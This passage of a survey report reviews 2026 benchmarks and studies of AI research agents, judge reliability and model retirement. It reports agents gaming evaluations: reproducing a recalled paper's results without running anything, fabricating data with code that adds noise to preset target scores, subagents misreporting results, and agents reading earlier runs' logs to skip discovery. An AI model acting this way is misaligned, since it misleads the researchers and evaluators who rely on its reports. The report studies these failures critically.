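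These percentages don't mean that agents can do two-thirds of a researcher's work, because each task is one step in a project that a person is directing. They also aren't comparable with ResearchClawBench's scores. Lin and colleagues kept only requests of medium or high difficulty, so everyday success rates may be higher.

### Papers the agent may already know

Hiding a paper works only if the agent can't recall it or find it elsewhere. One ResearchClawBench task comes from the paper that introduced AlphaGeometry, a system that proves theorems from mathematical olympiads. The agent receives 30 problems and is asked to develop a system to solve them. Claude Code instead wrote a report about AlphaGeometry that named the system, cited the hidden paper and repeated its result of 25 problems solved.

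This report scored 29.6, the highest of any system on the task. All of its points came from two criteria, which covered the published success rate and the 100 million training examples (0.4 × 32 + 0.35 × 48). The judge awarded these points despite noting that the report gave no evidence that the agent had run the system. The agent may have remembered the paper from training or found it online. Xu and colleagues do not describe any measure to stop agents from finding the hidden papers, whereas SciWorkBench gave its agents no internet access.

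Some tasks include the answer in their descriptions or data. An astronomy task asks for the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, and gives the published value in its description. The graphene task's description names the mechanism that its third criterion rewards. In a task on simulated black holes, the notes on the data state the typical errors that the rubric checks for, and the files contain synthetic numbers generated to match those errors. Every agent scored between 44 and 47.4 on that task, although it required little more than plotting the files correctly.

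Fei and colleagues limited their 70 open-ended tasks to papers from 2024 onwards, which reduces the risk that a model was trained on the paper it is asked to rediscover. But a model released in 2026 may well have been trained on a 2024 paper, and the 30 tasks with a target include older papers. Their judge provides a stronger safeguard by comparing the agent's report with its code and logs, so an agent that remembers the answer and fakes the work can still fail.

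ARE-bench avoids much of the problem because its tasks come from researchers' own sessions rather than published results. Lin and colleagues also check that the files and instructions contain nothing from after the chosen request. For the other two benchmarks, running each task without its data would be a useful control, because a score that barely changes would show that the task is testing what the agent already knows.

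### Valid answers that differ from the paper's

A rubric may penalise a good analysis for taking a different route from the published one. One energy task is to find a fast way to estimate the internal properties of a battery. The rubric requires exactly 20 simulations, run with a particular program and lasting 111.50 seconds in total. Qwen3.6-Plus used 500 simulations from a simpler model and received 5 out of 100 for that criterion. The judge cited the missing program, the number of runs and the missing time.

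Its overall score of 22 was the best on the task. The low score was partly justified because its predictions were much less accurate than those in the rubric. But one criterion is duration, which depends on the computer, so a researcher could improve on the original method and still miss it. The same problem affects the analysis of failures, where an experimental design that differs from the paper's counts as a mismatch even if it is no worse.

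Xu and colleagues intend the paper to be a reference rather than an answer key, and stronger evidence can earn more than 50. They caution that a score above 50 only suggests a possible discovery, which would need further verification. Using the paper as a reference works when a criterion asks for a better result, but not when it lists the settings of one particular run.

The other two benchmarks give agents more freedom. AutoResearchEval scores open-ended tasks on whether the process is rigorous and consistent rather than on whether the conclusion matches the paper. This is fairer to new answers, but it doesn't establish whether a careful agent reached a true one. Lin and colleagues wrote checks that don't prescribe a method, so any valid solution should pass. Some checks cover requirements the researcher never stated. Lin and colleagues included these only if a competent researcher could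 have inferred them at that point, which is a matter of judgement.

### Agreement between model judges and experts

The graphene score shows why someone needs to check a model judge against people. Fei and colleagues did this for 50 traces, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

- κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their judge is itself an agent that can open files and run code. It agreed with the experts on 92.1% of decisions about whether a failure pattern was present. Most patterns are absent from most traces, so chance would give about 68% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 for failure patterns and 0.83 for the broader root causes. A single call to Claude Opus 5, which saw only the transcript, reached a kappa of 0.53 for patterns and 0.62 for root causes. It found 63.5% of the failures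 the experts had marked, compared with 80.7% for the agent judge.

Fei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the files, which fits the earlier audit by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah. But the agent judge also had a more structured procedure, which may explain part of the improvement. The experts refined their categories over five rounds on the same 50 traces they later used to test the judge, so the validation may be somewhat optimistic, and a new sample would be a better test.

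Xu and colleagues report no comparison between GPT-5.1's grades and those of experts. Experts wrote and cross-checked the rubrics, but a judge can still misread a graph when using a good rubric. Differences of a few points between agents are therefore less certain than the decimal places suggest.

Lin and colleagues tested each task's judge with three controls: the original agent's work, an empty submission, and a fabricated one that looked complete but contained false content. The empty submission should score close to zero, and the fabricated one clearly below real attempts. These controls catch a judge that rewards appearance, but subtle errors like the graphene curve would be harder to detect.

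### Unequal budgets

Agents also spend different amounts of money and time on the same task. According to the June leaderboard, Claude Code cost about $5.30 a task on ResearchClawBench and Codex about $2.00. A builder could run Codex twice for less than one Claude Code run, though choosing the better of the two reports is difficult without the hidden paper.

Xu and colleagues plotted score against cost and running time and found only a weak relationship, most of it due to Claude Code. They suggest that the tasks may be too hard for current models to do reliably, so more computing doesn't consistently help. But the plot compares systems with different models and harnesses. A tester would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with several budgets to measure the budget's effect.

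In AutoResearchEval, a run ends when the agent submits its report or uses up its budget. If an agent ran out of budget before its final review, the check would be missing, just as it would be if the agent never tried to review its work. Lin and colleagues report cost alongside the score. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 2.6 times as much per run as GPT-6.1-Sol, and its task pass rate was 9.3 percentage points lower, so higher spending can't explain GPT-6.1-Sol's lead.

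## Human judgement of papers written by off-the-shelf agents

A benchmark built on published findings can't test whether an agent can answer an unanswered question, so someone has to judge the new work itself. In one 2026 study, the researchers who had posed the questions reviewed the agents' answers. In another, reviewers compared 117 agent-written papers with the code and data behind them.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

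In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and that paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

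Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was whether changes to a language model's weights can separate, measure and control its personality traits. For the second, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to sound when new data made such a model less accurate, but not when the data changed harmlessly.

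Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that accepts models from several suppliers. Each run had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate GPU credits, a virtual machine and open web access. The agent could delegate work to subagents. It also had to seek criticism from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

People intervened three times, to patch a bug in OpenClaw that crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models, to extend the five-day deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. They gave no advice on either research question.

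The agents completed all the other engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete typeset papers. They didn't get stuck in a loop of errors, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted they would. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error before the final draft.

### Why the authors rejected both papers

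On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper scored 1 (strong reject).

The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper claiming that signals from inside the model offer no advantage over ordinary methods. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this inference "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He also found that the alarm the paper recommended closely resembled existing methods. The alarm ranked a harmful change above a harmless one 76% of the time on artificially altered data and 60% of the time on real data, compared with 50% for guessing.

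The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It chose five traits, such as cheerful and formal, without a clear reason, and its results didn't extend to a set of ten traits. It trained the model on text full of words associated with a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, so a high score could reflect vocabulary alone. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper, did find one result interesting. A model trained only on the style of harmful answers did not start to behave harmfully in other ways.

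Neither a lack of money nor a lack of criticism explains these failures. Both runs spent less than half of their budget for model calls, and the agents' own reviewing subagent raised many of the authors' objections and never recommended acceptance over 15 rounds of revision. In one review of the TabPFN paper, the subagent pointed out that six failed statistics can't establish a general claim. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the subagent would have recognised a good one.

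### What two rejections can show

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same limits on time and model spending. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, which left little for larger experiments or writing. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes. But its experiments were still too small, and it contributed nothing new. This assessment is the researchers' own, as they report no score from the original authors for this run. Because the repeat changed both the model and the harness, it makes it less likely that the problems came from a fault specific to OpenClaw or Opus 4.8.

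The number of rejections is weak evidence by itself. An agent that succeeds on half of such questions would fail two in a row 25% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%, since 0.22² is roughly 0.05. The logs and reviews are more informative because they record how the work went wrong. Similar problems appeared in all five runs, including two pilots. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues more generally for studying a few long, messy tasks closely, as a complement to benchmarks.

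The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way to answer the questions. Africa wrote, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The agent had never seen that paper, so this complaint may partly reflect a preference for his own approach. Nguyen's main objection is harder to attribute to bias, because six failures don't prove a general claim, regardless of who wrote the paper. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent.

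Blind peer review would avoid some of these biases, but its decisions are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those accepted. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, ten independent submissions have a 65% chance of at least one acceptance.

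### 117 papers from three coding agents

Two projects are too few to show how often agents produce good or bad papers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, used a much larger sample and a less demanding review. They built ResearchArena, a thin orchestration layer that gives any coding agent the same short guidelines, which forbid invented results and references. The agent receives only an area of computer science, such as compiler optimisation or computer vision, and chooses its own question. It then plans and runs experiments and writes a paper, reviewing its own work as it goes.

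The researchers tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 areas, at an average cost of about $9 a paper.

Every paper went through three reviews. First, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, read only the manuscript and scored it on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. Next, all three coding agents reviewed each paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected the paper and its files together, focusing on integrity rather than novelty.

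| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and data | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or settings that contradict the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or inaccurate references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited for the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |

On the manuscript score, Claude Code matched the average human submission to ICLR 2025 (5.42). But the Stanford tool barely distinguished between accepted and rejected human papers, giving them average scores of 5.59 and 5.34. It recommended accepting 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. With an acceptance rate of 32%, a favourable recommendation would raise a paper's chance of acceptance only to about 41%. The same tool had recommended accepting early drafts in the shadow evaluations, and both agents cited those recommendations in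 their final reports.

Codex had the cleanest record partly because it attempted less. It often presented its work as a small pilot study, which made fewer claims that could be wrong but also provided less evidence. Giving Codex faster GPUs for the eight areas that needed them didn't improve its average score with code and data, which fell slightly from 4.50 to 4.26.

### How much the code and data changed the scores

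All three agents' scores fell when the reviewers could see the files, but the reviewers and their instructions had also changed. Codex was the harshest reviewer, with an average score of 2.89, compared with 3.95 from Claude Code and 5.69 from Kimi Code. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, access to the files would have appeared to raise the scores, to 6.2 for Claude Code's papers, 5.7 for Codex's and 5.0 for its own. The averages therefore can't show how much difference the files made. The contradictions that people found in the files are stronger evidence that checking them is worthwhile.

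None of the 117 papers reached the acceptance mark of 8 in the review with code and data, and the best averaged 6. Zhang, Wang and colleagues put no human-written papers through that review, and the result needs that comparison. If most accepted conference papers would also score below 8, we could conclude little about agents from this result.

Access to the files also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will act on what they contain. A Claude Code paper on compilers reported tests on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. The manuscript alone scored 5.60, and the reviewers who had the files still gave it an average of 5.33. Their instructions called for rejection when a paper's numbers contradicted its files, but at least one of them must have given 6 or more, because only even scores were allowed and the average was above 4.

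### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

In ResearchArena, fabricated results include invented data, but also references with wrong details and settings that differ from the code. A later benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), allows a closer look at where unsupported numbers come from. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. They also set the conditions that a successful follow-up must meet, which the agents saw in advance.

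Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, judged every paper together with its code and logs. No paper met all the conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check, which a paper failed if it failed any single item. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents, and it wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a second model in a different harness judge 30 of the papers again. It ranked the suppliers in the same order, so favouritism by the first judge probably doesn't explain the ranking. But the second model passed twice as many papers, so the number of failures is much less certain than the ranking.

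They also traced 256 numbers in 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. For example, an agent might report 91% accuracy on a difficult dataset when the 91% came from an easier one. A program that only searches the files for "91" would miss this error, and such searches accepted 87% to 95% of the misplaced numbers in the sample.

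Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the text around a number matches the number's source. It confirmed 85 claims, about a quarter of those it examined, and 78 of these confirmations matched the human labels. Most of the claims it couldn't confirm were also traceable, so unconfirmed claims should be checked further rather than rejected. Sakana's claim-to-source map could help with such errors too, but only if its audit agent checks that the linked file comes from the right run.

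### One invented experiment and four kinds of check

One of Kimi Code's papers shows how much the type of check matters. The paper proposed DU-VPT, a method for adapting an image classifier to pictures unlike those in its training data. The agent hadn't measured the results it reported. Its code generated each "measurement" by adding random variation to a preset target score. Some analyses described in the paper had no code.

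A model judge that reads only the text would see plausible averages with a realistic spread. The Stanford tool gave the paper 4.40, slightly above Kimi Code's average. A text-only judge can still detect exaggerated conclusions and contradictions within a manuscript. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) relied on such AI reviewers to assess five agent-written papers. Their ratings were favourable or borderline for a workshop, but nobody had calibrated them against human decisions.

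A human peer reviewer may know the field well enough to doubt a surprising result or notice a missing comparison. But NeurIPS doesn't ask reviewers to verify every line, and a carefully faked paper may contain nothing surprising. Acceptance, such as that of Sakana's paper at ALIFE, therefore doesn't mean that reviewers checked the underlying data.

An expert with the code can find the target scores in the script. The three coding agents with access to the files also marked the paper down, to an average of 2.67. Comparing the paper with its results files would probably not have been enough, because the files contained the same invented numbers. The reviewer has to trace each number back to the code that produced it.

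Rerunning the agent's code would produce nearly the same results, because the target scores are built into it. Implementing the method independently and running it on real images would test the method, and the results would probably differ. But the difference could come from a bug or a detail missing from the paper, so it wouldn't prove that the agent had invented its data. Independent replication is the best of the four checks for finding out whether a method works, but it is also the most expensive. Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Zhang, Wang and colleagues report an independent replication of any agent-written paper.

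In the rejected TabPFN paper, by contrast, the mistake was in the conclusion, and a careful reader could see it from the text. The agent had supplied a script to reproduce all the results, so checking the files or rerunning the code could have confirmed the numbers.

### Virtual worlds with hidden rules

A tester can avoid some of these difficulties by inventing a world whose rules nobody else knows. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) did this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, a study at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. Their agent, Albert, explored five simulated worlds modelled loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each had about five rules unlike those on Earth. Albert had up to 24 hours to propose hypotheses, test them with simulated instruments and submit a theory.

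With GPT-5.5 as its base model, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five rules. The successes are evidence that language models can do more than repeat or slightly modify rules they have already seen. But the worlds are much simpler than real science, and the testers had already chosen the question and supplied working instruments.

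Rowstron and Chadha also had to isolate the experiments from one another. In early runs, some agents looked for logs from previous attempts instead of discovering the rules themselves, so the researchers blocked access to those logs.

The scores are generous in two ways. Each model ran three times in each world, and only its best run counted. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of finding each of five rules, it would find 2.5 on average in a single run, but about 3.4 in the best of three. False rules were also not penalized, so a theory with three correct rules and two false ones scored the same as one with only the three correct rules. In a real laboratory, where nobody has the list of rules, a scientist would have to test all five claims to find out which two were false.

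## Model retirement and the reproducibility of agent research

A scientist who doubts an agent's finding may want to run the agent again. Every run in OpenScientist's preprint used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic retired on 30 November 2026, fourteen months after its release. Anyone with the data can still run the agent's saved code and check the survival model's score. But nobody can now use Anthropic's platforms to find out how often the same agent would produce a survival model that good.

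### What can change behind a model name

Retirement is the easiest change to a model to notice. Requests to a retired Claude model return an error, so the agent stops until its builder chooses another model.

A supplier can also point an existing name at a different model, which is harder to notice than a retirement. Suppliers often offer a snapshot with a dated name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, and a short name, such as gpt-5-mini, which may later point to a newer version. An agent that uses the short name keeps running, but its results may change. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-4o had three dated versions and that the default could change with each release. It also cites a test of whether models could identify prime numbers. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and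 June 2023, accuracy on this test changed by as much as 60%. The updates may have changed how the models answer rather than what they can do, but either change would affect an agent built on them.

A dated model name gives better protection, but the supplier can still change the software and hardware that run the model. It might store the parameters less precisely to save memory, move to different chips, or alter a hidden prompt or an output filter. Michaelov and colleagues say suppliers of closed models rarely disclose these details.

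A script from an older study may fail even if the model it names is still available, because the programming interface can also change. Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero so that repeated runs are more alike. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that includes a temperature setting. Earlier versions already rejected non-default temperatures for Claude 4.7 and later models.

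Replacing the model in a composed agent often leads to other replacements. The builder may have written the prompts, skills and error handling around the old model's behavior, and the crossed experiments showed that a harness that works well with one model can work badly with another. If the same model also judges the work, as in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, replacing it changes both the agent and the standard for its work.

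### Notice periods and actual dates

OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those made for Codex. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. In 2024 it promised six months' notice for most models. It also said at launch that each model would stay available until a specific date at least a year away. It now publishes a "not sooner than" retirement date instead, usually a year after release.

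These dates already affect several of the studies and systems described in earlier sections.

| Model | Role | Notice | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Reviewer of Sakana's generated papers | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Base model in OpenScientist's preprint | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 mini | One of the models tested in AutoResearchEval | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
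| GPT-4o (August 2024) | One of three models tested by Ríos-García and colleagues | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | Judge in ResearchClawBench | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 |

OpenAI gave three months' notice of GPT-4o's shutdown instead of six, and it lists no reason for the shorter period. After the shutdown, GPT-OSS-120B, which is open-weight, will be the only one of the three models tested by Ríos-García and colleagues that is still available.

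Retirement dates can also differ between platforms. OpenAI removed o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, eight months before its shutdown date for developers. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement schedule for Claude models, so a builder who uses Claude through Bedrock has to check Amazon's dates.

Builders have sometimes struggled to tell what a retirement notice covers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether the short name gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated snapshot was shut down. By November, OpenAI had listed the same shutdown date for both.

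Suppliers retire tools as well as models. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would shut down Agent Builder, a visual tool for assembling agents, and its Evals platform, which builders used to test their systems. It advised Agent Builder users to move to its Agents SDK, a code library, or to ChatGPT Workspace Agents. A team that relied on both Agent Builder and Evals had less than six months to rebuild its agent and the tests needed to check whether the new version worked as well.

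### The judge behind Sakana's scores

Nature published Lu and colleagues' description of the AI Scientist and its automated reviewer on 25 March 2026. Four weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would retire o4-mini, the model the reviewer used. The shutdown date fell in the month Sakana released the Agentic Scientist, whose papers o4-mini had scored.

After OpenAI shuts down a model, it may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using it. Without such an arrangement, no one can score new papers with a reviewer that relied on that model. If Sakana's current system averaged 5 under o4-mini and its next system averaged 6 under a new judge, the papers might be better, or the new judge might give higher scores to papers of the same quality.

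In June 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 mini as the replacement for o4-mini, but by August it recommended GPT-5.6 Terra. Two laboratories that followed this advice two months apart would therefore use different models as the judge.

The reviewer's validation against conference decisions doesn't carry over to a new model either. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a preprint of the Nature paper, measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers. It scored 66% on papers from 2025, the same as human reviewers in a NeurIPS experiment. But the two made opposite mistakes:

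| | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers it would accept | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

A replacement could match o4-mini's balanced accuracy and still be much stricter, which would lower every score. Sakana's reviewer has changed models before. The 2024 paper on the first AI Scientist describes a version that ran on GPT-4o and reached 70% ordinary accuracy on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022. That result can't be compared directly with o4-mini's because the test papers and the accuracy measure both differ.

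Yamada and colleagues also used the reviewer to show that newer base models produce better papers. Adding new points to that trend with a different judge could create a false jump or hide a real one. Because the papers are text, Sakana can score the old ones again with the new judge and compare all of them on one scale. It should also test the new judge against human decisions. *AppliedScientist* (2026) did this for its own reviewer with 650 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2026 before relying on the scores.

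A reviewer model that anyone can download would avoid the shutdown problem. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) used one, DeepReviewer-14B, to score papers from its own system and five others. But a fixed judge can become less reliable as the papers change. Singh and colleagues, whom Trišović cites in the study described next, found that judges trained on the output of today's models do poorly on output from later ones.

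### How long scientists keep using a model

Researchers also abandon models that are still available. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. Trišović used GPT-4.1 mini to classify, from the sentences around each citation, whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it. It classified 22,504 of the papers as having used a model.

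For each model, Trišović divided the number of users in each year by the number in its best year, then fitted a curve:

- use = β₀ + β₁τ + β₂τ²

Here τ is the model's age in years. When β₂ is negative, use rises and then falls. The time to peak, −β₁ / (2β₂), is the age at the top of the curve. The lifespan is how long the curve stays above half its maximum, which is √(2 / |β₂|) if the maximum is 1.

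| Release year | Models | Time to peak | β₂ | Approximate lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 4.0 years | −0.06 | 5.8 years |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 years | −0.08 | 5.0 years |
| 2021 | 6 | 2.9 years | −0.15 | 3.7 years |
| 2022 | 14 | 2.0 years | −0.26 | 2.8 years |
| 2023 | 19 | 1.5 years | −0.45 | 2.1 years |

The last column is only a rough guide because it applies the formula to one curve per release year, while Trišović's main estimates come from a separate curve for each model. With each later release year, the time to peak fell by 27% and the lifespan by 23%. Release year predicted both much better than a model's size, design or openness did.

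The trend for recent models is less certain than the overall direction. A model released in 2023 has only three years of data, and a curve of this type passes exactly through any three points, so its fit can't be tested. Trišović also had to leave out models whose use was still rising, which excludes the slowest to peak. When she kept only models with at least four years of data, the yearly fall in time to peak shrank from 27% to 18%. The fall remained statistically significant, so short records don't explain the whole pattern, but they may explain part of the 27%.

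Citations are also an indirect measure of use. Papers appear months after the research, and scientists may not cite a model that has become a routine tool. The data over-represent English-language and open-access papers. GPT-4.1 mini found only 58% of the sentences that described real use, although this affects the shape of a curve less if the share it missed stayed steady.

For research agents, the study's main limitation is the set of models it covers. All 62 date from 2023 or earlier, and 53 of the 55 in one breakdown were open. Anyone could have kept a copy of the open models, so their decline in use mostly reflects researchers' choices. The study therefore can't show how much retirement shortens the useful life of a closed model like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extending the study will require a new classifier, because the current one relies on GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI plans to shut down on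 14 January 2027.

### The case against closed models in science

McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) argue that closed models put transparency and reproducibility at risk in psychology (*Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*). They want researchers to favour open models and report their methods in a standard way.

Michaelov and colleagues make a more detailed case. Besides the uncertainty about versions, they argue that outsiders can't tell whether an answer came from the language model itself or from a hidden prompt, filter or search tool. Closed systems also withhold information such as the probability a model gave to each possible answer, which researchers often need to measure its confidence. Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

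- A closed model can show that a task is possible, or propose a solution that people can verify.
- It can support claims about how well a model performs, or which of two models is better, only if the supplier guarantees stable versions and comparisons account for the hidden parts.
- It can't support research into a model's internal workings.

If an agent finds a better training program, the program remains useful after the agent's base model is retired, because other people can still run it. But a claim that the agent succeeds on 60% of tasks describes the runs that took place, and it becomes less informative about future runs each time the supplier changes the model. Most of the benchmark results in earlier sections are claims of this kind.

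The closed models may still be better. Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is a poor reason to choose one, because the same uncertainty about versions affects the reports. This argument is good when the difference is small. In ARE-bench, however, GPT-6.1-Sol completed 66% of tasks and the best open-weight model about 40%, and an unannounced update is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. A builder who needs the work done can also compare the models on their own tasks.

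Another reply is that researchers can archive the code and traces, which protects the finding itself. A reviewer with the full record can recalculate the numbers, look for the step where an analysis went wrong, and score the output with a new judge. But a trace can't show what the agent would have done with a different prompt, or how often it would succeed again. Traces from closed systems may also have gaps, as Codex's do.

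Saved outputs can preserve a paper's data after a model is retired, but new experiments need the model itself. In an earlier case described in *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026), OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue Codex, which nearly a hundred papers had used. Codex was then the name of a model rather than a coding agent.

Suppliers could solve much of this problem by keeping old models available. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when it retires them, and it has committed to preserving its models' parameters for the long term. It hopes to offer past models again one day. Anthropic still provides the retired Claude Opus 3 to developers on request, but it has not promised to do the same for every model.

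### Testing a replacement

When a supplier announces that it will retire a model, the builder has to find out whether the agent will work as well on the new one. OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend testing before the switch. The builder needs a fixed set of tasks and scoring method, along with a record of the old setup: the dated model snapshot, the harness and tool versions, the prompts and skills, and the traces. The builder then runs the agent on those tasks several times with each model in the same period. Old scores alone are a weaker baseline, because the serving software may have changed since the builder recorded them.

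The number of runs depends on how small a loss the builder wants to detect. Suppose the old version succeeds 60% of the time and the builder wants to notice a fall to 50%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size), the number of independent runs for each version is:

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The first bracket comes from the significance level and the power, the second measures how much single runs vary, and 0.1 is the size of the fall. The two versions together need 770 runs, which would cost roughly $6,900 at ResearchArena's average of about $9 a paper.

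Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% takes about 95 runs per version, while detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530. With 40 runs per version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 22 percentage points, so a test could find no significant difference despite a serious loss. It is better to decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, then switch only if the test rules out a larger one.

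Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce these numbers. Each task then gives a pair of results, and only pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails help to show which is better. If b is the share of pairs in which only the old version succeeds, and c the share in which only the new one does, the number of pairs is approximately:

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

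The saving depends on how much tasks differ in difficulty. In all three cases below, the success rate falls from 60% to 50%.

| Tasks | b | c | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally difficult | 30% | 20% | 385 |
| Half easy (90% falls to 80%), half hard (30% falls to 20%) | 21% | 11% | about 245 |
| Each version always gets the same result on a given task, and the new one solves nothing the old one couldn't | 10% | 0% | about 70 |

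Pairing doesn't help in the first case, because knowing the task doesn't help predict the result. In the second, both versions usually succeed on easy tasks and fail on hard ones, so comparing them task by task removes much of the variation. The third case is unrealistic for agents, whose results vary from run to run, but it shows how far pairing could reduce the cost.

Repeating tasks has its own limit. Ten tasks with 25 runs each would give 250 pairs, but the new model's failures might all come from two of those tasks, which would reveal little about how the agent would perform on other work. A builder who can run 250 pairs will usually learn more from 50 tasks with five runs each.

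The builder can't run the old version after the shutdown, and a 60-day notice period leaves little time to write tasks, fix the scoring and complete hundreds of runs. Anthropic has usually deprecated its models about a year after release, so a builder can reasonably prepare the test when adopting a model. If the judge is also about to retire, the builder should score the saved outputs with both the old and new judges while both are available. Otherwise the builder can't tell how much of a change in scores came from the new judge and how much from the new agent.

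### Open-weight models as a fixed reference

An open-weight model can't disappear like this as long as someone keeps a copy. Michaelov and colleagues recommend that researchers record where and when they downloaded the model, and what software and hardware they used, because the same parameters can give different results on different systems. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company is more convenient, but the company may change its serving software.

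A builder who prefers a closed model can still use a stored model as a control, by running both every month on a fixed task set in the same harness. If both scores fall, the likely cause is something the models share, such as the harness, a database or the judge. If only the closed model's score falls, the supplier may have changed something. The comparison can show the builder where to look first, but it can also mislead, since a harness update might affect only one model.

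An open-weight fallback has to perform well enough as well as remain available. In SciWorkBench, Kimi K3 scored 47 in Claude Code, and Claude Opus 5 scored 57 in the same harness. On a harder task the gap may be larger, or the open model may fail altogether. For example, Sakana's run with DeepSeek V4 Pro never reached 50% on the Doc-to-LoRA problem. A builder who wants an emergency replacement should include it in the same paired test before the main model's supplier sends a retirement notice.

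## Suppliers that withdraw or restrict a model: OpenAI and Cursor

When a supplier retires a model on schedule, every customer loses it and has some time to prepare. A supplier can also stop serving one customer, suspend a model overnight, or keep selling it but block certain requests. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, an AI code editor. Like the research agents in this report, Cursor combines other companies' models with its builder's own software, so a research agent could lose a model in much the same way.

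### From cutoff notice to new agreement

Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when SpaceX agreed to buy it in June 2026. Shah and Kalia of Reuters put the price at $60 billion in shares. SpaceX had merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, Codex and others. When the purchase closed on 14 August, OpenAI was supplying a product owned by a direct competitor.

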